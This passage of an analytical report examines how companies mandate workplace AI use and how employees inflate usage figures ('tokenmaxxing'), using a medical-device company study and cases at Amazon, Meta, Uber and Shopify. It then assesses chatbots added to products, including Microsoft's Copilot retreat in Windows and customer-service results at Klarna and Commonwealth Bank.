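Press reports can show that employees game usage targets, but not how much of the usage is fake. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could estimate the fake share in *When Less Is More* because they had the full text of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to the company's AI assistant from March to December 2025. The company built the assistant on DeepSeek models and trained it further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

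About 5,000 employees outside production got access on 1 March, and by the end of the month only 14.8% had tried it. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of them to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short received a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they fell short again.

In April, 31.2% of employees tried the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once. The other 41% still hadn't used it after three months under the mandate, so the company can't have enforced it very strictly.

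Many employees who used the assistant did just enough to meet the target of 200 queries a month. Of the employees' monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were 220 or fewer. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7% to 8%. Someone using the assistant to prepare for hospital visits would have no reason to stop at 200 or to wait until the end of the month.

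Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task. A query counted as repeated only if the same employee had already typed exactly the same words that month. An AI model judged whether each query was related to the employee's work, and its labels agreed well with those of three people who checked 1,000 queries. Some of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. But a sensible question about a product would count as work even if the employee didn't need the answer, so the true share of filler could easily be higher than 31%.

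### Halving the target

In July 2025, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and the branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the lower target at once, eight adopted it later in the year, and 15 still required 200 queries in December.

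The confusion gave the researchers a comparison. Usage might have fallen after July anyway, for instance because the novelty wore off, but that would have happened in all the branches. Suppose average use drops from 120 queries to 85 in branches that switch, and from 120 to 114 in branches that don't. The effect of the lower target is then (85 − 120) − (114 − 120) = −29. Gong and colleagues made this comparison for all employees and months at once with the equation

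queries = employee's usual level + effect of the month + β × (1 if the branch has switched, 0 if not) + chance,

where β is the effect of the lower target. It is a fair estimate only if the branches would otherwise have followed similar paths. The branches that switched resembled the others in their staff and their earlier AI use, and the trends did not diverge before the switch. Employees in branches that had not switched also kept stopping near 200, so news of the lower target does not seem to have changed their behaviour.

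| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other queries, related to work | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +15% |

The total fell by about 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, or about 73% in a version that allowed each branch its own trend over time. In both versions, most of the queries that the higher target had added were repeated or off-task.

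The small change in work-related queries is an average of two opposite changes. Employees who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month under the old target now submitted about 20 fewer work-related queries a month, while the rest submitted about 14 more. The first group may have lost some useful practice, or the queries it stopped submitting may have been filler that looked like work. Across all employees, the queries that the AI model rated most relevant to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month, so the company probably lost little of value.

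The rise in sales is harder to explain. Sales staff submitted about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which would probably have saved them no more than an hour or two. Each such query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales in the same data, so 28 fewer would correspond to 0.7% higher sales, a tenth of the estimated effect. The lower target may have helped in other ways, such as by sparing staff a rush to fill the quota at the end of the month when they could have been closing deals. The sales figures cover only eight branches, so the true effect could be much smaller than 7%, although the result held when Gong and colleagues left out any one branch.

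The study can't show whether the company was right to impose the mandate, because every branch started on the same day and there was no comparison group. The mandate probably explains why the share of employees who had tried the assistant jumped from 15% to 46% in a month, but trying it was only a means to an end, and Gong and colleagues did not observe whether anybody used its answers. No branch had a target of 50, or demonstrations without a target. Better models might also have given more people a reason to continue past the minimum.

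### Leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

By the spring of 2026, people in the technology industry were using the word "tokenmaxxing" for running up AI usage to score well. Token counts are even easier to inflate than query counts, because an AI agent can keep using tokens all night.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and early in 2026 it began tracking their token use on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, published in May. Employees said colleagues were giving unnecessary tasks to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents. Amazon had told staff it would not use the token figures to evaluate them, but several believed managers looked at the figures anyway, which can make the figures a target in practice. One employee admitted to 404 Media that they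 had cheated after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

Amazon later withdrew a leaderboard called KiroRank. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, citing a Financial Times report, says the senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI." The company said that a group of employees had built KiroRank and that it was never an approved tool. Its announcement to staff gave the more flattering explanation that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use.

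Amazon also denies that it requires teams to use AI or treats usage as a measure of performance, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. This is compatible with the 80% target, which applies to developers as a group. But a manager whose team stands at 70% has a reason to press the remaining developers to use AI. Amazon now measures "normalised deployments", which track how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This measure should be harder to inflate than a token count, though developers might still split one change into several.

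At Meta, too, an employee rather than management created the leaderboard. It ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 employees and awarded titles such as "Token Legend", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user consumed 281 billion, an average of more than 100,000 tokens a second, which is possible only with automated agents.

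Estimates of Meta's bill vary widely. Sixty trillion tokens would cost $300m at $5 per million, the price Munis uses for the top user. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates that the month's use would cost $900m at list prices, and guesses that Meta paid more than $100m after discounts.

Management did not build the leaderboard, but it had given staff reasons to compete. Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the best performers. The leaderboard went offline two days after The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee took it down without being asked, whereas Gergely writes that Meta abolished it. One Meta engineer suspected that the company had welcomed the heavy use because it could train its next coding model on the records. That is a guess, but if it is right,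 even pointless prompts had some value to Meta.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have all invested heavily in the technology they urge their staff to use. According to Roytburg, the rising value of Amazon's stake in the AI developer Anthropic made up nearly half of the profits in a recent Amazon earnings report. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Such companies benefit when others believe that demand for AI is growing, regardless of how their own employees use it. A customer such as the medical-device company has no such interest, so the technology giants are a poor guide to why ordinary firms set targets, though a better one to how employees respond.

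### How to look busy with AI

A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, worried about keeping the job, described some of the methods to Gergely. The engineer asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, even though the AI took ten times longer. The engineer also used tokens to prototype features they never meant to build and to do tasks that would have been much faster by hand. Many of these uses would have counted as work-related in the medical-device study.

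Salesforce engineers had a desktop widget that compared their spending with an expected minimum, recently $100 for one coding tool and $70 for another. They could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everybody does that, the average keeps rising even if nobody finds a new use for AI.

Gergely spoke to only a few engineers at these companies. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 business customers for *TokenBudgeting* and concluded in June that the well-known cases were unusual and came from poor incentives and lax oversight. They cite data from the payments company Ramp, whose median customer spent $136 per employee on AI in a year, while the top 1% spent at least nearly $90,000. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of AI spending to investors and expects that spending to keep growing, so they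 may be inclined to play down the waste.

They are probably right that few companies have run up bills like Meta's, but employees can game usage targets without running up a large bill. Employees at the medical-device company wasted their own time more than tokens, and no finance department would have noticed.

### Uber's budget

The ride-hailing company Uber is mainly a customer of AI developers, so it resembles most firms more closely. It encouraged engineers to use AI coding tools and ranked teams on a leaderboard by how much they used them. Within four months, it had spent its entire 2026 budget for these tools, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). "I'm back to the drawing board," the chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information (Bratton, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*).

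Uber was spending on AI about three times as fast as it had planned. That could mean waste, or that Uber had underestimated a very useful tool. A remark in May by Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, is stronger evidence of a problem. He could not connect the rising use with more useful features for customers, and said "That link is not there yet." The features may have existed, but Uber had paid for a year's worth of AI without being able to tell.

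In June, Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). Employees can ask for more, and Uber decides case by case, which at least lets them explain what the tokens are for. Without an exception, the limit cuts good and bad uses alike. A company that knew which uses were worthwhile could stop only the others.

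By August, Naga was announcing the end of the "tokenmaxxing era". Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools and lowered its cost per token, partly by changing the default model and showing engineers what they spent. However, Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, points out that Naga did not say whether the company was using more or fewer tokens in total. Total spending can rise even when the price per token falls. Rogelberg cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, which together would raise spending to 2.75 times its earlier level.

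### Asking what the tokens bought

According to Gergely, Shopify had a leaderboard before any of these companies but largely avoided the problem. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, celebrated the heaviest users in 2025 but also wanted to see why someone had spent, say, $1,000 in a month. Shopify has since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people don't compete to top it. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the system can cut off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional. This has caught runaway agents and revealed faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar also learned more from seeing who had the highest cost per token than from seeing who used the most tokens, because people with expensive tokens tended to be doing in-depth work.

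Thawar's conversations with heavy users probably matter more than the new name. An employee who had used tokens just to climb the ranking would have to invent a purpose for them, and Thawar could hear about good uses and spread them. But this account comes from the executive in charge, whereas Gergely's accounts of Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce come from engineers. Shopify's engineers may see their dashboard differently.

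Other companies have changed what they reward. Omnisend, the software firm that gave raises for AI use that helped the business, judges employees by the time and money they save, their tangible results, and how widely colleagues adopt their methods (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). Employees can exaggerate the hours they save, but it is harder to get colleagues to adopt a useless method. Rewarding adoption by colleagues also gives employees a reason to share tricks they might otherwise keep to themselves.

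In April 2025, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that performance reviews would take AI use into account. Employees asked whether the company just wanted AI for AI's sake, and within a year von Ahn had dropped the measure and gone back to judging them on how well they did their jobs. Dropping such a measure removes the reason to fake usage, but it also removes the push for people who would never try the tool on their own.

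One large American airline goes furthest in tying tokens to results. Huang and colleagues report that it sets aside part of each project's expected revenue for expenses and pays for tokens, travel and contractors out of that money. The rule should prevent a bill like Uber's, but it would also make a search for new uses very hard to fund, because nobody can state the expected revenue of a use they haven't found. Under such a rule, Millbrook's chief executive could get tokens for the chatbot, but a product manager couldn't get them to find out what clinics needed.

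A generous token budget lets people try things, as an exploration budget does, but it pays only for the tool, not for the hours it takes to learn it or for anyone to check the results. If Millbrook gave each of its 400 employees $250 of tokens a month, it would spend $1.2m a year, more than the $1m it would have cost to investigate ten possible uses and get an answer on each. Employees might find more good ideas with the tokens than the search would have produced, but the company would end the year without a list of uses unless somebody recorded the results and had the power to stop what failed.

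A company may already have the records it needs to see how employees use an AI tool. The medical-device company had stored every question its employees asked, but headquarters halved the usage target without looking at them. It could have used them to find out which teams were asking real questions and what they wanted to know. Staff may become more guarded if they know managers read their questions, but a summary by department would have been enough.

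## Chatbots added to products and how customers responded

A company can order its employees to use an AI tool, but not its customers. If Millbrook's chatbot doesn't help clinics, they will ignore it, whatever target the chief executive has set. Customers' use of a chatbot is therefore a better guide to its value than employees' query counts. A company can still make this evidence less reliable by putting the button where nobody can avoid it, or by adding the cost to everyone's subscription.

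### Why it is so often a chatbot

A basic chatbot takes little engineering. The software finds a few help articles relevant to a customer's question, sends them with the question to a model rented from an AI developer, and displays the reply. Two programmers could build a demo within days. The chatbot would sit in a corner of the screen, so nobody at Millbrook would have to change the appointment calendar or the billing system. FazeShift's invoice system, by contrast, has to work with accounting software, bank records and email, and a mistake could cost a customer money.

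Chatbots are also easy to demonstrate. A content manager quoted in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) said that generative AI "just answers like a person", which makes it intuitive to use but makes its errors harder to notice. If a chatbot gets 80% of questions right, a presenter at a trade fair can rehearse five questions and show executives five good answers. A clinic that asks five questions of its own has a 67% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

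A chatbot also lets a team launch a feature before finding a use for it. To build a button that sends reminders about unpaid bills, the team must first decide that unpaid bills are a problem worth solving. If it builds an open text box instead, customers have to work out what to use it for. The company learns from their attempts only if someone reads their questions.

Companies can also advertise a general assistant without identifying a use for it. In *Microsoft suggests Copilot button can 'fix everything' and has 'main character energy'*, Allan (July 2026) criticised Microsoft for marketing its Copilot assistant's button in those terms. Such a broad claim gives customers no idea which problem to try the assistant on first.

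### What reaches the product team

Productboard, which sells product-planning software, surveyed 101 product leaders in 2025 for its *CPO Survey on AI in Product Management*, and 51% said AI was their leadership's top priority. Some of their teams had to add AI features for customers and others had to use AI in their own work, so the figure doesn't show how many had received an order like Millbrook's. With so few respondents, chance could shift the 51% by about ten points in either direction.

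Productboard argues that companies invest too much in tools and too little in people. Its evidence is that 85% of the leaders planned to invest in AI tools, while only 2% called talent development their biggest focus. These answers aren't comparable, since a leader can plan many investments but have only one biggest focus. Productboard also considers it a misstep that 57% of teams put just a quarter of their resources into AI products, but that may be plenty for a team that doesn't yet know where AI helps its customers.

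The lack of searching may have more to do with shifting business priorities, which 76% of those asked in the survey blamed for teams and executives being out of step. A product manager who expects priorities to change by spring has good reason to finish something before then instead of starting a six-month study of clinics.

In focus groups, Díaz and colleagues also found pressure to adopt generative AI with little guidance. The 30 participants were American technology workers, seven of them product managers, who talked about using AI at work as well as building it into products. A researcher at a startup described users' uncertainty about chatbots: "Am I chatting with a human or a robot?" The groups met in October and November 2023, and many companies will have written rules about AI since.

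A product manager can seldom refuse an order from the chief executive, but can respond with figures. Suppose clinics call Millbrook 1,000 times a month, and 600 of the calls are about card terminals that have lost their connection. The help pages cover the questions in half of the other 400 calls, and half of the clinics with those questions would try a chatbot before calling. The chatbot could prevent at most 100 calls, while software that reconnected the terminals automatically could prevent up to 600.

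The chief executive's response would suggest why the company wanted a chatbot. An executive who wanted fewer calls would put the programmers to work on the terminals, but one who wanted a product to show at the next trade fair would probably still want the chatbot, because a terminal that stays connected is less interesting to demonstrate.

### Copilot spreads through Windows

Microsoft added Copilot to many parts of Windows 11 and later removed it from some of them. *Paint, Snipping Tool and Notepad app updates begin rolling out* (2025), a Microsoft post from September, described an "Ask Copilot" button in the screenshot program Snipping Tool and AI functions for writing and summarising text in Notepad. The same month, Microsoft added Copilot commands to the menu that appears when users right-click certain files. In October it began adding a floating Copilot button to the web version of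 its file-storage service, OneDrive, according to a Microsoft notice to administrators.

In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, wrote that it was "evolving into an agentic OS", an operating system in which AI carries out tasks for the user. The post drew thousands of overwhelmingly negative replies, according to Windows Central's *You won*. According to ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* (2026), some users asked why Microsoft was adding AI when it could be making Windows faster and more reliable. Unnamed sources then told Windows Central that Microsoft had paused work on further Copilot buttons for Windows' built-in programs.

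On 20 March 2026 Davuluri announced the retreat in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026). The company would reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad, and concentrate on uses that were "genuinely useful and well-crafted". The post also promised a movable taskbar, fewer disruptive updates and a faster File Explorer. It didn't explain how Microsoft had decided which entry points were unnecessary, or state how many people had used them.

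### Removed, renamed and added

The changes that followed were more mixed than the announcement suggested.

| Part of Windows or Microsoft 365 | Change in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Snipping Tool | Copilot button gone by late April | Removed |
| Notepad | Copilot became "Writing tools" in April | Renamed, with the same functions |
| File previews in OneDrive and SharePoint | Suggested Copilot actions from late April, on by default | Added |
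| Taskbar | "Ask Copilot" box withdrawn from testing in August | Withdrawn, with an optional version planned |
| File Explorer menu | Eight commands give way to one, "Ask Copilot", from mid-November | Merged, and open to more users |

Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026) called the Notepad change misleading because the program could still generate and rewrite text with AI. Microsoft also renamed the "AI features" heading in Notepad's settings "Advanced features", according to Neowin's *Microsoft begins removing Copilot from Windows 11 apps* (2026). One switch under that heading turns the AI off, but the new name makes it less obvious where to find the switch.

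The additions to file previews began about a month after the March promise. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, says the aim was to improve how users "discover" what Copilot can do. File previews weren't among the four programs named in March, so this didn't break the promise, but it might still disappoint users who had hoped for fewer prompts.

The old Copilot commands in File Explorer included "Summarize", "Compare files" and "Extract text". They worked only on files synced with OneDrive and only for customers with the premium version of Copilot. Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) explains that the new command, "Ask Copilot", also works on other files and for customers with the basic version. More people can therefore reach Copilot from the menu, although the menu is shorter. The new command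 also opens a conversation, which leaves more of the choice of what to do with a file to the user, while the old commands were based on guesses about what people wanted.

Microsoft said it had withdrawn the Ask Copilot box from the Windows 11 taskbar partly to "incorporate your feedback", but didn't say what the feedback was. It was also merging its consumer and business Copilot apps, which would have required changes anyway. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* adds that one group at Microsoft builds the ordinary Windows search box while others built the Copilot one. When several teams in a large company have reason to add AI, users may end up with overlapping buttons even if nobody planned it.

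Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*, reported in September that Microsoft still wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows. In November, TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11* reported that Copilot was due to come to the taskbar's search box, this time only for users who opted in. Some doubted it would stay optional.

Later that month Microsoft demonstrated Copilot finding and fixing faults on a PC, as Allan (2026) describes in *'Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?'*. This is closer to a use case than a general chat button, because people know when their email is broken and Microsoft can check whether the fix worked. The feature will run only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI, so it also gives people a reason to buy one.

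### What the retreat says about the motive

A company betting on learning would remove a failed feature, but outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft removed the Snipping Tool button because few people clicked on it or because a few people complained loudly. Thousands of angry replies represent a tiny share of Windows users. Some of the anger had little to do with whether the buttons were useful. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* reports an outcry on social media in October after a Microsoft executive said that AI had helped the Windows design team work faster.

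Microsoft also has a motive that most companies lack, because it sells Copilot. Each Copilot button in Windows advertises a product that some users will later pay for, so a button that rarely helps anyone could still be profitable. Millbrook has no premium chatbot to sell, so it can't justify an unhelpful button this way.

### The word "AI" on the label

Renaming Notepad's assistant would make sense if the old name was putting people off. *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology* (2024), by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu, reports experiments in which American adults read descriptions of products and services that differed only in whether they mentioned AI. In one experiment, people who read that a smart television used AI were less willing to buy it. The effect was stronger for purchases that people considered risky, such as medical devices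 and financial services.

The participants answered a questionnaire and spent no money. A shopper who dislikes the word may still buy the television if the picture is good. Attitudes may also have changed since 2024 as more people have become used to AI, but a related result from 2025 suggests that the distrust had not disappeared. Across 13 experiments, *The Transparency Dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, found that people who disclosed using AI in their work lost some of others' trust, though trusting a person is different from buying a product.

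Microsoft could test the label properly by showing "Copilot" to a random half of Notepad's users and "Writing tools" to the rest, then counting how many in each group still used the functions a month later. Even then, the new name might do better because it describes the task more clearly, not because it leaves out a brand people dislike. A third group could see "AI writing tools".

An AI label may put off customers while pleasing investors, who have sometimes rewarded AI claims with a higher share price. A company facing both reactions would do better to talk about AI on earnings calls and leave the word off the product. If it advertises AI to customers who don't want it, it has either misjudged them or cares more about another audience. But some business customers may want the label because their own boards are asking what they have done about AI. A chain of clinics could choose Millbrook's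 software for that reason without ever using the chatbot.

### How many customers pay

Few of Microsoft's business customers had paid extra for Copilot by the start of 2026. In January the company reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, about 3% of the more than 450 million seats for the business versions of Microsoft 365, the office software it works with. Employers buy these seats, so the figure doesn't show how many employees use them, and it leaves out everyone who uses a free version.

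A very large company can still earn a lot when only a small share of its customers pay. At the original list price of $30 a month, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4bn a year. If Millbrook had 2,000 clinics and 3% of them paid $30 a month for the chatbot, it would earn $21,600 a year. Almost all of the chatbot's value would have to come from clinics that stayed with Millbrook because of it, and that effect is much harder to measure than sales.

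Many companies include an assistant in the subscription and raise the price for everyone, so sales don't show whether customers want it. Microsoft did this with its consumer subscriptions. ITPro reported that Australian regulators had sued the company, alleging that it misled subscribers by telling them to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that left Copilot out. Any subscribers who didn't know about that plan may have paid the higher price without wanting Copilot.

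Click counts can also mislead. A product team with a target for chatbot use can reach it by making the button bigger or opening the chat window automatically, much as employees can reach a target with pointless queries. Repeat use is harder to inflate. If 500 clinics open Millbrook's chatbot in its first month and 40 are still using it in the sixth, most of the early use was probably curiosity. It would be worth calling those 40, because they may have found a use that Millbrook never looked for.

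### Customer service

Customer service is one of the few areas where companies have published detailed results. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that an assistant it had built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents.

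In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This was only a partial reversal. Klarna had relied too heavily on its AI assistant, but the assistant was useful and continued to handle a large share of the chats.

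Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, cancelled the cuts and admitted it had not considered everything it should have.

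The best-measured success was a tool for support agents, not a chatbot for customers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that, like Millbrook, sells business software to small firms. An AI tool read the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

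### How the companies chose and tested these uses

Unlike the bank, the software company applied AI to a task it already measured, and its agents could catch a bad suggestion before a customer saw it. It also rolled the tool out gradually, which showed what would have happened without the tool. The bank had a figure for the calls its bot had saved, but announced the job cuts before it was clear that its staff had less to do.

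Klarna measured more than most companies do, but its measures could have hidden some of the damage, because a customer who gives up in frustration also ends the conversation quickly and may not come back. Sellers of customer service bots have the same problem. Intercom launched its bot, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved. A seller should earn little from a useless chatbot under this pricing, but Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, so it can earn money from some failures. Millbrook could check for this by calling a random sample of these customers a week later and asking whether their problem was solved.

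The support agents' tool also had very little publicity value, because customers saw only a human agent who replied a little faster. An executive looking for something to announce would have had little reason to choose it over a chatbot. But companies can also test visible chatbots carefully, as the wine app CellarTracker did with its own.

These cases involve very different generations of the technology. Most of the support agents received their tool in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024. A chatbot built on a model from late 2026 would probably make far fewer mistakes than either. But even with a better model, Commonwealth Bank would still have needed to find out how many calls its staff were taking, and Millbrook's customers still wouldn't care about a chatbot when their card terminals were down.

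### Which cases become public

Outsiders hear mostly about the chatbots that do very badly or very well. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The award was only about C$800, but the case made news around the world, partly because the airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people. The chatbot was probably an older kind of program, since the passenger used it in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, but commentators often cite the case as a warning about generative AI.

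Vendors publicise successes because they help sell the product, and companies that buy AI have their own reasons to do the same. Klarna, for example, was heading for a stock market listing, which followed in September 2025, so potential investors were part of the audience for its figures. Hardly anyone has a reason to write about a chatbot that a few customers tried and then forgot.

Selective reporting can give a misleading impression of how chatbot launches turn out. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 companies launch chatbots. Twenty of the chatbots embarrass their owners, 30 save a lot of money and 950 make little difference. The press reports ten of the embarrassments, vendors publish 15 of the successes, and five of the 950 come to light by chance. Someone who reads all 30 accounts will find embarrassments in a third of them and successes in half, even though 95% of the launches made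 little difference.

Researchers could get a fairer picture by choosing cases before their outcomes are known. They could list every software company that announced a chatbot in a given quarter and check each product a year later. Because of the Notepad case, they would also need to check whether a missing chatbot had only been renamed.
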